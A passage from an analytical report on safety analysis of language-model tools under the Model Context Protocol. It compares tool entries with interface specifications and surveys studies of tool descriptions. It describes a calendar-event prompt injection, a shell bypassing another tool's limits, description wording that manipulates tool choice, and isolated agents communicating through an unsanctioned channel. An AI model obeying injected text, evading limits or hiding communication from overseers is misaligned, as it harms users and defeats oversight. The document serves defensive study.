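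Her best-known objection to conventional hazard analysis is that parts can all meet their specifications and still interact unsafely. According to the online summary of her work, the software behaved as its designers intended in almost all software-related aerospace accidents. Mars Climate Orbiter is an exception, since its ground software violated a written requirement, but a system can still be dangerous when it meets every requirement.

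Two requirements from the ship's track-data worksheet can combine in this way, even when the radar and computer both work as specified. When more tracks arrive than the link can carry, the radar sends those of the nearest approaching aircraft first. The computer rejects any track more than half a second old. During a large attack, tracks of more distant aircraft would wait past the half-second limit and disappear from the computer's picture. If one of those aircraft were carrying a long-range missile, the ship might not respond until after the aircraft had fired.

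Both rules could appear in a complete ICD, under priority and legality checks. Someone who knew to check one against the other could find the hazard, but nothing in the document would prompt a reviewer to compare them.

To improve documentation, Leveson proposed the intent specification, which describes a system at seven levels, from project plans to daily operations. It records each engineering decision and the reasons for it, and links those reasons to hazards, assumptions and detailed requirements. For example, the half-second rule would link to the hazard of firing at an aircraft's old position and to the assumption that the radar can send every track on time. An engineer who later gave some tracks priority over others could see that the change affected this assumption.

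An intent specification contains the same information as a detailed conventional specification but arranges it so that people can find it when they need it. Leveson wants experts in the system to be able to read even the specification's formal models, because she expects those experts to find most of the safety-related errors, and automated tools and formal proofs to find fewer.

### STPA in four steps

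Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands whether or not a component has failed. It models a system as controllers, which can be people or software, that give commands and receive feedback.

First, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and lists the hazards that could lead to them. On the ship, one loss would be the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and one hazard would be that the launcher can fire at an aircraft whose identification is out of date. The team turns each hazard into a design rule, such as a ban on firing until the computer has confirmed the aircraft's identity.

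In the second step, the team draws the control structure. The operator gives a fire command to the computer, which gives a launch command to the launcher. The radar's tracks and the launcher's status return as feedback. Many of these links match flows in the N-squared matrix, but the team also records each controller's model of the system. The computer's model, for example, may show an aircraft as hostile because of a label the computer received a minute ago.

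The third step is to examine each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Way to be unsafe | Example on the ship |
|---|---|
| Someone or something needs to give the command but does not | The computer sends no launch command while a missile approaches |
| The command itself is unsafe in the circumstances | The computer sends a launch command after an aircraft has been relabeled as friendly |
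| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The launch command arrives before the hatch opens |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator's permission to fire stays on after the target has left |

In the fourth step, the team works out how each unsafe command could happen. The computer might fire at a friendly aircraft because the new label arrived late, because nobody designed a message to carry label changes, or because the software ignores changes once the operator has chosen a target. In the last two cases, all the equipment could be working as designed. The team also looks for reasons the launcher might not carry out a safe command correctly.

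STPA overlaps with the guide words, which also include "early", "late" and "commission". The main difference is that a team using guide words starts with the flows in the matrix and asks what harm each could do, while an STPA team starts with the harm and asks which commands and feedback could lead to it. Starting with the harm makes it easier to notice that a flow is missing. In the ship's original matrix, for example, the operator had no independent way to know whether the launcher was ready. An STPA team would find this gap when it asked what feedback the operator needed before giving the fire command.

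Supporters of failure-based methods can reply that the two approaches are complementary. Fault trees and component analysis can help estimate how often a battery will fail, or whether two backup systems are likely to fail together, which STPA does not do. This fits Morris and Massie's advice to use component analysis as a second step. Counting hazards would not settle which approach is better, because one method lists unsafe commands and the other lists faulty parts, so the same danger could appear once in one list and five times in the other.

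Both methods also need much of the same information about interfaces. If an ICD doesn't specify when a launch command should arrive, switching methods won't provide that information.

The Forrestal fire shows why a safety team might want both component analysis and STPA. Component analysis could have drawn attention to the bent pins and the switch that shorted out in tests. With STPA, a team could have asked what would happen if the crew connected the launcher too early, while the aircraft was still on a crowded deck.

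## What a language-model tool entry records and omits

To apply guide words or STPA, analysts need a written record of what crosses each interface. The tool entry is the closest thing to such a record for a language model's tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a valid entry can contain only a name and an almost empty schema. A longer entry helps but still covers only one tool, and some hazards arise only when a model uses several tools together.

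### The parts of an entry

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is a program that connects a model to servers. The client requests each server's list of tools and adds the entries to the model's context. The specification in force in December 2026 dates from July 28 of that year. Its maintainers plan to release the next version on March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

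The *Tools* (2026) chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification describes what a tool entry contains. The protocol's schema reference defines which parts are optional.

| Part | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An identifier that should be unique on its server | Yes |
| Input schema | The tool's parameters and their types | Yes |
| Description | What the tool does, in natural language | No |
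| Output schema | The structure of the result | No |
| Annotations | Hints about the tool's behavior | No |
| Title and icons | A name and pictures for people to see | No |
| Metadata | Extra fields that developers define for themselves | No |

GenMCP, a software library that generates its code from the official schema, has exactly these eight fields (title and icons are separate fields).

The input schema uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data. It must define the arguments as an object, meaning a set of named values, but it doesn't have to name any of them. A schema with no further requirements accepts any arguments. If a server supplies an output schema, its structured results must match it, and the client should check that they do. Without an output schema, the result can be free text.

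The annotations include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes could destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended outside world, as a web search does. If a developer leaves them all out, the client should assume by default that the tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call may have further effects, and that the tool reaches outside entities.

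Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts the argument behind this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it. The post distinguishes hints from contracts and recommends access controls or other enforcement wherever an annotation would be useful only if it were true. Unlike an annotation, an ICD is a contract in this sense.

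The post adds that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, but a safety reviewer would need better evidence.

### A pump with one parameter

Suppose the ship's radar needs cooling water, and a developer lets a language model control the pump. The pump and its limits are fictional. The developer writes this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "set_pump_speed",
  "description": "Sets the pump speed",
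  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"speed": {"type": "number"}},
    "required": ["speed"]
  }
}
```

This entry is valid and more detailed than the protocol requires. But if the model sends 60, the pump could do three different things, depending on the unit. At 60 revolutions per minute, it would almost stop, and the radar would overheat. At 60 percent of its full speed of 3,600 revolutions per minute, it would run at 2,160. If the number is the frequency of the motor's electricity supply, 60 hertz would drive a common type of motor at about 3,600 revolutions per minute, which might burst a hose.

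The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the user the arguments before making the call. Here the officer would see "speed: 60" and be no better able than the model to interpret it.

The next table compares the entry with the main fields of the Navy's form for an interface requirements specification (IRS). "Free text" means a developer could write the information in the description but has no standard field for it.

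| IRS field | In the entry | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | set_pump_speed | Name |
| Data type | Number | Input schema |
| Range of values | Missing | Input schema |
| Size and format | Missing | Input schema |
| Precision | Missing | Input schema, as a step size |
| Status reporting | Missing | Output schema |
| Units | Missing | Free text |
| Accuracy | Missing | Free text |
| Timing and frequency | Missing | Free text |
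| Sequence and other constraints | Missing | Free text |
| States and modes | Missing | Free text |
| Senders and recipients | Missing | Free text |
| Error control and recovery | Missing | Free text, plus an error flag in the result |
| Criticality for safety | Missing | Free text; the "destructive" hint comes closest |
| Method of verification | Missing | Free text |
| Versions of the two sides | Missing | Outside the entry: the server reports its own version |

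The entry fills two of the 16 fields. The "destructive" hint is a poor substitute for a safety flag because it separates changes that destroy something from changes that only add something. Changing a pump's speed does neither, so two careful developers could set the hint differently. The server's version number is also weak evidence because the protocol doesn't verify it, and clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

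### What a schema could state

The developer could easily close some of the gaps by setting a minimum of 600 and a maximum of 3,000, and allowing only multiples of 10. Servers must validate their inputs, so a call for 60 would fail, and the model could use the error message to correct the call. Developers often leave such limits out, although the notation has always supported them.

The missing range affects several guide words. Under "more", the schema accepts a speed of one million. Under "reverse", it accepts −60, which might run the pump backward. Under "coarse incorrect", it rejects the word "fast" but accepts any number. A team can't tell from the entry whether the server would catch these values, so it should record "unknown" for each in its worksheet.

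A schema can also hold conditions. For example, if the tool had a second parameter for the mode, the schema could limit the speed to 600 whenever the mode was "maintenance". But a condition can check only the arguments in a single call, not whether the radar is actually under maintenance or whether the water valve is open.

Units are harder to record because JSON Schema has no standard keyword for them. A developer can put them in the parameter's name, such as "speed_rpm", or in text. In one chapter of the specification, a weather tool's output schema describes its temperature as Celsius. Another weather tool there has no output schema, and its sample result gives 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A reviewer with only the second tool's entry would have to run the tool to learn the unit.

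### What has no standard place

Timing is the clearest gap. Clients should set time limits for calls, but no field records how long a call normally takes. If the pump needed 20 seconds to reach a new speed, a client that timed out after 10 seconds would report a failure while the pump was still accelerating, and the model might then tell the officer that the cooling had failed. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of MCP servers, recommends that developers publish expected delays on a separate card for each server.

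A server can indicate the age of its data by attaching a modification time to each item in a result. This timestamp is optional and arrives with the result, so a reviewer who examines the tool entry beforehand can't tell whether it will be included or how old the data may be.

The entry also has no field for how the equipment responds to faults. If the pump loses contact with the server, it might keep its last speed, stop, or run at full speed. NASA's outline for interface documents lists error detection and correction, as well as initialization, which here would include the pump's speed when power returns after a cut.

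MCP lets a server flag a result as an error, but developers use the flag unreliably. Microsoft's researchers tested 1,470 servers and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check the results for errors. It classified 3,536 of the 5,983 unflagged results, or 59 percent, as errors. Many popular servers need a login that the automated tests lacked, which may have raised the figure. Still, a missing error flag is poor evidence that the pump has changed speed.

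A tool entry has no field for preconditions either. The pump might need an open valve before it starts, because running dry would damage it. If a second tool opens the valve, neither schema can require the model to call that tool first. A Model Context Protocol list from spring 2026 includes a draft proposal for checks before a call, but the July version added no field for them.

The entry also doesn't list who may command the pump. The specification requires the server to control access and allows it to offer different tools to callers with different credentials. This may work well in operation, but a reviewer who has only the entry can't tell whether a model that orders spare parts for the ship could also stop the pump.

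A developer could put all of this in the description. The specification recommends doing so for one kind of timing. If a tool creates something temporary, such as a shopping cart, the description should state when it expires. Developers can also define their own metadata fields, but the maintainers' March post warns that ordinary clients won't read a field they don't recognize. In either case, no standard check would reveal that the information was missing.

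An IRS can leave things out too, since its fields apply only where relevant. But an earlier edition of the Navy's form makes some omissions visible by requiring a project that drops a paragraph to keep the paragraph's number and title and note that it was tailored out. In a tool entry, a speed parameter without a maximum looks the same whether any speed is safe or the developer never considered a limit.

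That edition also allows existing commercial documents to replace all or part of an IRS if they contain the required data. A tool entry's format would therefore not rule it out, but this one lacks most of the data.

### One model and many tools

An N-squared matrix shows a different problem, which better descriptions of single tools would not solve. Suppose the developer gives the model five tools:

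| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | arguments | arguments | arguments | arguments | arguments |
| results | **read_temperature** | | | | |
| results | | **search_manual** | | | |
| results | | | **read_repair_log** | | |
| results | | | | **set_pump_speed** | |
| results | | | | | **send_message** |

Each tool receives arguments from the model and returns results to it. With T tools, the entries therefore document 2T flows at best. The other T(T − 1) cells, from one tool to another, are blank. Together these make up all the cells off the diagonal:

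(T + 1)T = 2T + T(T − 1)

The blank cells correctly show only that no tool sends anything directly to another. The model can copy or adapt any tool's output into any other tool's input, so each blank cell stands for a possible route through the model.

| Tools | Documented flows | Undocumented routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,450 |

For each documented flow there are (T − 1)/2 undocumented routes, which is two with five tools and about 25 with fifty. A team that applied all 13 guide words to 2,450 routes would have 31,850 prompts. At one minute each, this would take about 530 hours. (The count leaves out routes from a tool's output back to its own input, which the matrix has no cell for.)

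Most of the servers Microsoft surveyed had four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256. Users often connect several servers to the same model, so a model can have access to more tools than any one server provides.

The model should use the radar's temperature to choose a pump speed, but some other routes on the ship are dangerous. If the manual recommends 60 percent, the model might send 60 to a pump that expects revolutions per minute. The repair log might also contain a month-old note to keep the pump at zero while a technician replaces a hose. If the model acts on that note during an attack, the radar overheats even though all five tools have worked as designed.

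The protocol now depends on such routes. Until July 2026, a server could track a series of calls through a shared session. The new version removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). In the shopping example, one tool creates a cart and returns its identifier, which the model passes to a second tool that adds an item. The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than hidden sessions because the model can see the identifier and "thread it between tools".

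A visible identifier is better for a reviewer than a hidden session because it appears in the record of calls, but the protocol treats it as ordinary text. No field in either entry connects the first tool's output to the second tool's input, so a reviewer has to infer the link from similar names. Redmond's program for finding chains of faults had the same weakness, because it could match two systems only if engineers had used the same words for both.

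Attackers can exploit these routes. The maintainers' March post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. The model had a calendar tool and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Because language models can't reliably separate a user's instructions from instructions in the material they process, the event's text could lead the model to run the attacker's code. An accurate entry for the calendar tool would not have revealed this hazard, because the danger came from the tool that runs code. The maintainers conclude that risk depends on all the tools a model has in a session, and that annotations on one tool can't describe it.

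### Why a central computer is different

A fire-control computer also connects the other components of its system. In the ship's matrix, the cell from the radar to the launcher was blank, but a bad track could still reach the launcher through the computer and send a missile the wrong way. Defense engineers have worked with such computers for decades, so they might see nothing new in a language model with five tools.

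The computer differs in that someone has specified how its outputs depend on its inputs. Under the 1994 defense form for a *Software Requirements Specification (SRS)*, developers state what the software must do and how they will check each requirement. They put the interface requirements in the same document or in an Interface Requirements Specification (IRS) that it refers to.

For the fire-control computer, the specification might require the software to calculate the target's position from the track and to take the number of missiles only from the operator's order. A reviewer can then conclude that a wrong heading could misdirect a missile but should not launch a second one. This rules out many of the ways an error in an input could affect an output, and testers can check the rest.

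A language model with general tools has no equivalent document. It generates each argument from everything in its context, including the repair log, the manual and the officer's question. Its developer can instruct it to ignore old repair notes, but it may still use them. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly notes that ordinary software handles the same function call the same way every time, whereas a model asked whether to bring an umbrella might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is.

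Ordinary software isn't perfectly predictable either, and its requirements can be wrong, as Lutz found on Voyager and Galileo. Developers can also make a language model's effects more predictable by putting ordinary code between the model and its tools. For example, the code could accept a lower pump speed only if a reading from the last ten seconds showed the radar's temperature below a set limit. The old repair note could then no longer cause the pump to stop while the radar was hot. A reviewer could analyze that code like any other software, but would have to look for it outside the tool entries. Without such code, the reviewer has to assume that any output can affect any input.

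### Descriptions that change the system

A tool description is part of the model's input, so changing its wording can change what the model does. An ICD can influence a radar only through the engineers who use it, and rewording a sentence in it for clarity doesn't change how the radar behaves.

Anthropic has found this effect large enough to use in engineering. Its model Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to web searches, which biased the results, and Anthropic's engineers improved this by rewriting the search tool's description. They also report that small refinements to tool descriptions helped an earlier Claude model achieve the best score at the time on a software engineering test.

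This makes the description an awkward place for safety information. Suppose a reviewer adds a warning that speeds above 3,000 revolutions per minute could burst a hose. The model might become too cautious and leave the radar hot, or it might handle the pump better. Someone would have to test the model again to find out, even though the pump and its software had not changed. A developer who shortened the description to improve the model's performance might remove the figure the reviewer needed.

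The entries also affect each other. All of them go into the same context, and Anthropic notes that together they can steer the model's behavior. A new description for the repair log could therefore change how the model uses the pump, and an engineer who reviewed only the edited entry would miss this.

### Changes without a second signature

The earlier edition of the Navy's form requires a title page with a version, a date and spaces for two signatures, where applicable. The developer's representative signs to release the document, and the customer's representative signs to approve it. A tool entry has no standard field for any of these.

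A server's list of tools can change at any time. Servers that support change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but the notice doesn't include the changes. To find them, the client has to request the new list and compare it with the old one. In Microsoft's survey, only 226 of the 1,470 servers, about 15 percent, declared support for these notices. By contrast, a change notice for an ICD shows the old text beside the new, and both sides review it before it takes effect.

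Changes to the protocol's rules go through a formal process, but no comparable process covers changes to the tool entries written under them, such as the entry for a ship's pump. Under the schedule that the maintainers announced in November 2026, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release. In the last month before a release, only critical fixes can go in, and each needs a full vote of the core maintainers. Features that the maintainers decide to retire must keep working for at least twelve months.

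A tool can also change while its entry stays the same. If the developer switched the pump's parameter from percent to revolutions per minute, the description "Sets the pump speed" would still be true. Vague descriptions make such changes hard to detect because they omit the details that the new behavior would contradict.

### Tools that open other routes

Some tools are so general that their entries record almost nothing about what crosses the interface. A shell tool, for example, runs any command a person could type into a terminal. Its entry may contain a single text parameter called "command", with an accurate description and a correct type. The model might use this parameter to read files, send data over the network, install software or control other machines.

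A shell takes up one row and one column in the N-squared matrix, like any other tool. The flows behind it depend on the computer's files, network connections and permissions, but the tool entry lists none of these. The specification contains a milder example, a database tool with parameters for a region and a query. The query could look up one record or, if the database allows it, delete thousands.

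A shell can also let the model bypass the safety measures in other tools. Suppose the developer gives set_pump_speed a limit of 3,000 and the server enforces it. If the shell can reach the pump's controller over the network, the model could use the shell to send a speed of 3,600. The pump's entry would be complete and accurate, but its limit would not protect the hose.

Several routes to the same equipment can cause confusion even when none bypasses a limit. Microsoft gives the example of Magentic-One, a team of software agents that could reach the code-sharing site GitHub through a web browser, a terminal or an MCP server. If one agent switched to a different version of the code in the browser, the terminal would stay on the old one. Similarly, if a model changed the pump's speed through the shell, the pump's own tool might still show the previous value.

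To cover a shell in a hazard analysis, a team would need to put everything the shell can reach on the diagonal of the N-squared diagram, including the pump's controller. The team could get that list from the computer's network settings and permissions, and could shorten it by making them more restrictive. The maintainers' March post recommends network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) wherever a developer needs a guarantee.

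Even a list of permitted connections may be incomplete. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

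## Surveys and experiments on tool descriptions

The pump's one-line description is fictional, but real ones can be as brief. PayPal's official server describes its create_invoice tool as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most descriptions leave out information a safety reviewer would need, and that some are wrong. Experiments from the same years show that wording affects which tool a model chooses and how often it completes a task, but they don't measure whether a reviewer can find hazards.

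### What 856 descriptions leave out

In February 2026, Hasan, Li and colleagues reported on 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, including PayPal's, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (In software engineering, a "smell" is a sign of poor design that may cause trouble later.) They took the servers from four earlier studies that had tested models on real tools, so the sample probably favors well-known servers.

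The team listed six components that a good description should have, based on Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, such as tutorials and research articles. Three language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored each component of each description from 1 to 5. An average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Component | What it should tell the model | Descriptions with a defect |
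|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases where the tool may fail | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Enough detail, in at least three or four sentences | 79.1% |
| Examples | What correct use looks like | 77.9% |

Of the 856 descriptions, 831 (97.1 percent) had at least one defect. That figure overstates the problem for a safety reviewer, who can manage without examples and with a short description if it is complete. The figures for limitations and parameters matter more, because those are the parts of a description where a reviewer would first look for a pump's highest safe speed or the meaning of "60".

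The test is too easy in other ways. None of the six components specifically covers units, timing or the response to a fault, so a description could score well and still leave most of the Navy's IRS fields blank. The team also used models instead of people as judges, reasoning that models are what process the descriptions. The three models agreed well on every component except examples, where agreement was moderate. But they were judging whether a model could use the tool, which is less than a reviewer needs to know.

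A reviewer can't avoid the problem by choosing servers from large companies. Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any component between the 23 servers maintained by official organizations and the 80 maintained by the open-source community. With only 23 official servers, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Descriptions that are wrong

Wrong information is more dangerous to a reviewer than missing information. A reviewer who finds no unit in the pump's entry can write "unknown" in the worksheet and ask, but one who finds the wrong unit may write "no hazard" and move on.

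Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, also published in February, looked for both problems in 10,831 servers that they had collected from five public sources by March 2025. They extracted each tool's description and the code behind it, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, compare the two. The model grouped the problems it found into categories, which the team organized into 18 types of defect under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. These eight are the most relevant to a hazard analysis:

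| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| Wrong parameter meaning | 3,449 |
| No description of return values | 3,093 |
| No description of a parameter | 1,285 |
| Unclear limits on what the tool does | 1,137 |
| Behavior in the code that the description omits | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Wrong parameter type | 203 |

Wrong meanings were 17 times as common as wrong types. This fits the fact that a schema can check types but can't catch a wrong unit, such as the one that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter.

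The percentages are less certain than the counts because the paper calls the cases servers in some places and tools in others, and a server can have many tools. The paper treats the 7,894 repeated names as 73 percent of the servers, and on that basis about 32 percent would have a wrong parameter meaning.

In a later survey, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the tools' code and found that 9.93 percent were inconsistent. This could be compatible with the figure of 32 percent, because a server counts toward that figure if even one of its descriptions is bad, and the servers in the later survey averaged almost nine tools each. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, but asked it each question twice, once looking for agreement and once for inconsistency,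 and used a further step to resolve conflicting answers.

Their definition is useful for hazard analysis because it separates what a tool is for from what else it does. A description is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

Here Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings. Each has two versions, the one the description claims and the one the code produces. The two versions of the function must match exactly, but the code's effects need only be among those described, so a description can list an effect that never happens and still pass. In one of the paper's examples, the description of a weather tool mentions only a weather query, but the tool also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. In an N-squared matrix, that report would be a flow to a component missing from the diagonal.

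Shi and colleagues also count a description as inconsistent if it is too vague to show what the tool does. But "Sets the pump speed" would probably pass, because it is true and names a single function. So a reviewer can't assume the other 90 percent of descriptions are complete.

### One name for several tools

Repeated names were the most common defect in the larger survey. Wang and colleagues attribute this to developers choosing generic names, such as read_file or get_data, that make sense inside one program but become ambiguous when a model has tools from many programs.

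In the missile defense trial, two names for one message could hide a hazard. If unrelated tools share a name, a search could wrongly connect them. For example, the ship's model might have two tools called send_message, one for the engine room and one for other ships. A record of calls that lists only tool names wouldn't show whether a note about a failing radar went to the engineers or to another ship.

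Microsoft researchers found both problems in a 2025 survey. They counted name collisions between 775 tools, with "search" appearing on 32 servers and send_message on nine. They also listed many names for web search tools, including websearch, web_search, search_web and google_search. Matching flows by name across these servers would produce false links and miss real ones.

The 775 collisions are about 6 percent of the 12,643 tools whose schemas Microsoft measured, far below 73 percent. The two figures probably measure different things. Microsoft's researchers counted tools, after removing servers with identical features. The 73 percent figure may instead count servers, and in a collection of more than 10,000, a single common tool name could be enough for a server to be included. A repeated name causes trouble only if one model has access to both tools, so neither figure gives the share of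 real systems with an ambiguous name.

Some programs that run models already handle tools that share a name. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, reports an error, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds a unique prefix to each name. A prefix lets the model call the right tool, but a reviewer also needs the same prefixes in the hazard worksheets and the record of calls.

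### Tools that crowd each other out

Microsoft researchers use the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well alone make the whole system less effective when a model has them all. One cause is long results. The researchers measured the results of 1,312 tools that they had called successfully, counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Half the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but sixteen returned more than 128,000, and one of those returned 557,766, more than GPT-5 could hold in its context.

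This is a shared-resource hazard, like an overloaded radio link. If the ship's repair log returned half a million tokens, there might be no room left in the model's context window for the radar's temperature. Both tools' entries could still be complete and accurate by MCP's standards, because MCP has no field for the size of a result. A reviewer who applied the guide word "more" to the log's output could find the hazard, but would have to run the tool to learn how likely it was.

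The number of tools matters too. Microsoft cites research in which a large set of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85 percent. It also cites OpenAI's advice to aim for fewer than 20 tools at a time. Adding a harmless tool could therefore make a model worse at using a dangerous one. These figures date from 2025, and the researchers expected newer models to handle large tool sets better.

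### Richer descriptions and task success

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions help models. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, navigation and web search. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions to cover the missing components.

The researchers couldn't work out all of a tool's limitations from the existing text, so they ran each tool on at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail. A tool for historical share prices, for example, returned nothing for a request covering a single day, because its start and end dates have to differ. The original description didn't mention this, and a reviewer with only the tool entry would probably have missed it.

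Four models from 2025 then attempted the tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed with original descriptions | Tasks completed with richer descriptions | Average steps with original descriptions | Average steps with richer descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

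Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67.46 percent. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area.

The gain is better supported than the drawbacks. For the first three models in the table, the team took the results with original descriptions from an earlier study because repeating those runs would have been too expensive. Only Qwen3-Next ran under the same conditions with both sets of descriptions, though its new descriptions were shortened to fit its context. It completed 49 tasks with the new descriptions and 36 with the originals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), and its average number of steps fell by about a quarter. According to one of the paper's charts, 74 percent of its tasks took more steps, which is compatible with the lower average only if some of the others took far fewer.

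The evidence of harm is weak. Two of the four declines were in web search, where the team had also switched to a different search server. Each of the other two was a difference of one task.

The team also tested combinations of components. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5 percent of the time with only the purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5 percent with all the components. It succeeded 47.5 percent of the time with the purpose and limitations, and 40 percent with the purpose and parameter explanations, the same as with the original descriptions. There were only 40 finance tasks, and no combination was best everywhere. But a developer who followed this result would cut the limitations and parameter explanations, which a safety reviewer needs most.

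A model can also have a high success rate and still create a serious hazard. If it guessed the pump's unit correctly in 98 of 100 calls, it would score 98 percent on a benchmark. A hazard analyst would check whether either of the other two calls could burst a hose.

### How wording changes the choice of tool

The largest effects in these experiments come from text that adds no information. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that were identical except for an edit to one description. They ran every test in both orders because models favor some tools based on their position in the list. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent.

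One edit to a tool's description added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then correctly used the edited version in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" also made both models use it more, though the effect was much larger on GPT-4.1. Mentioning famous companies and people increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool but had almost no effect on Qwen's.

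Choosing between identical tools is harmless, but real alternatives differ. If the ship had two tools for the pump and only one enforced the speed limit, promotional wording in the other's description could lead the model to choose that tool and bypass the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested larger differences with GPT-4o-mini. They wrote good and bad descriptions for ten types of server and made 1,000 requests. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, from 6.2 to 17.8 percent. Accuracy added 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5. Completeness had a larger effect when the request was detailed.

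The researchers then took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one description in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72 percent of the time. The paper compares this with the 20 percent expected from random choice, not with how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the gain from rewriting is uncertain. The experiment also replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so it provides no evidence about the most common defect found in the survey.

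The model couldn't see the code, so it couldn't check which description was accurate. The gain from accuracy must therefore have come from something in the text that tends to go with accuracy, such as precise detail, and a false description could have that too.

*BiasBusters*, an October 2025 study of models including versions of GPT and Gemini, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. It identified the meaning of the description as the main cue, and corrupting descriptions and parameters together changed Gemini's choices substantially. The disagreement with Faghih and colleagues may come from the kind of praise tested. Their strongest edit was partly an instruction to call the tool, which goes beyond ordinary advertising.

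*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, May 2026; not the Wang who led the server survey) is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models, and it supports the effect of praise. It tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than a single superlative. In exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favored sales-heavy descriptions, but less than the other models did. Wang treats the main results as provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. Both of the main models are also small, so praise may have less effect on stronger ones.

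The results on tool limits are the important ones for a safety reviewer. Neither GPT-5.4 model ever chose a tool that couldn't cover the region or language in the request, however much praise the tool had. But with praise, nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too small in 51 percent of trials, up from 16 percent without. It did worst with a 300-megabyte file and tools that could handle 5 megabytes or 2 gigabytes, picking the 5-megabyte tool half the time without praise and 80 percent of the time with it.

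A model may ignore a limit even when the tool description states it correctly and clearly. Putting the limits into separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49 to 88 percent. Removing the praise while leaving the limits in ordinary text gave 84 percent, so most of the improvement came from removing the praise.

Information about what a tool returns can matter even more than praise. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested agents that write short programs to call their tools. Adding return information changed outcomes by up to 40 percentage points for two of the three agents. Wang and colleagues found this information missing in 3,093 cases. A hazard analyst also needs it to say what a wrong result would look like.

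### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared the hazards reviewers find using tool entries with those they find using fuller specifications. The existing experiments measure which tool a model picks and whether it finishes a task. They can show that an entry is inadequate for the model, but even an entry that works perfectly for the model could lack information a reviewer needs to identify hazards.

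Two studies come close to testing whether tool descriptions can support hazard identification. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had ChatGPT carry out parts of an STPA with varying amounts of detail about the system, and examined how complete and relevant the results were. It didn't use tool descriptions. *SafeToolBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recognize risky instructions to an agent, and performance fell by at least 10 percent when the assessment left out the tool's properties. This suggests that information about tools helps in spotting risk, but GPT-4o judged one instruction at a time and didn't list a system's hazards.

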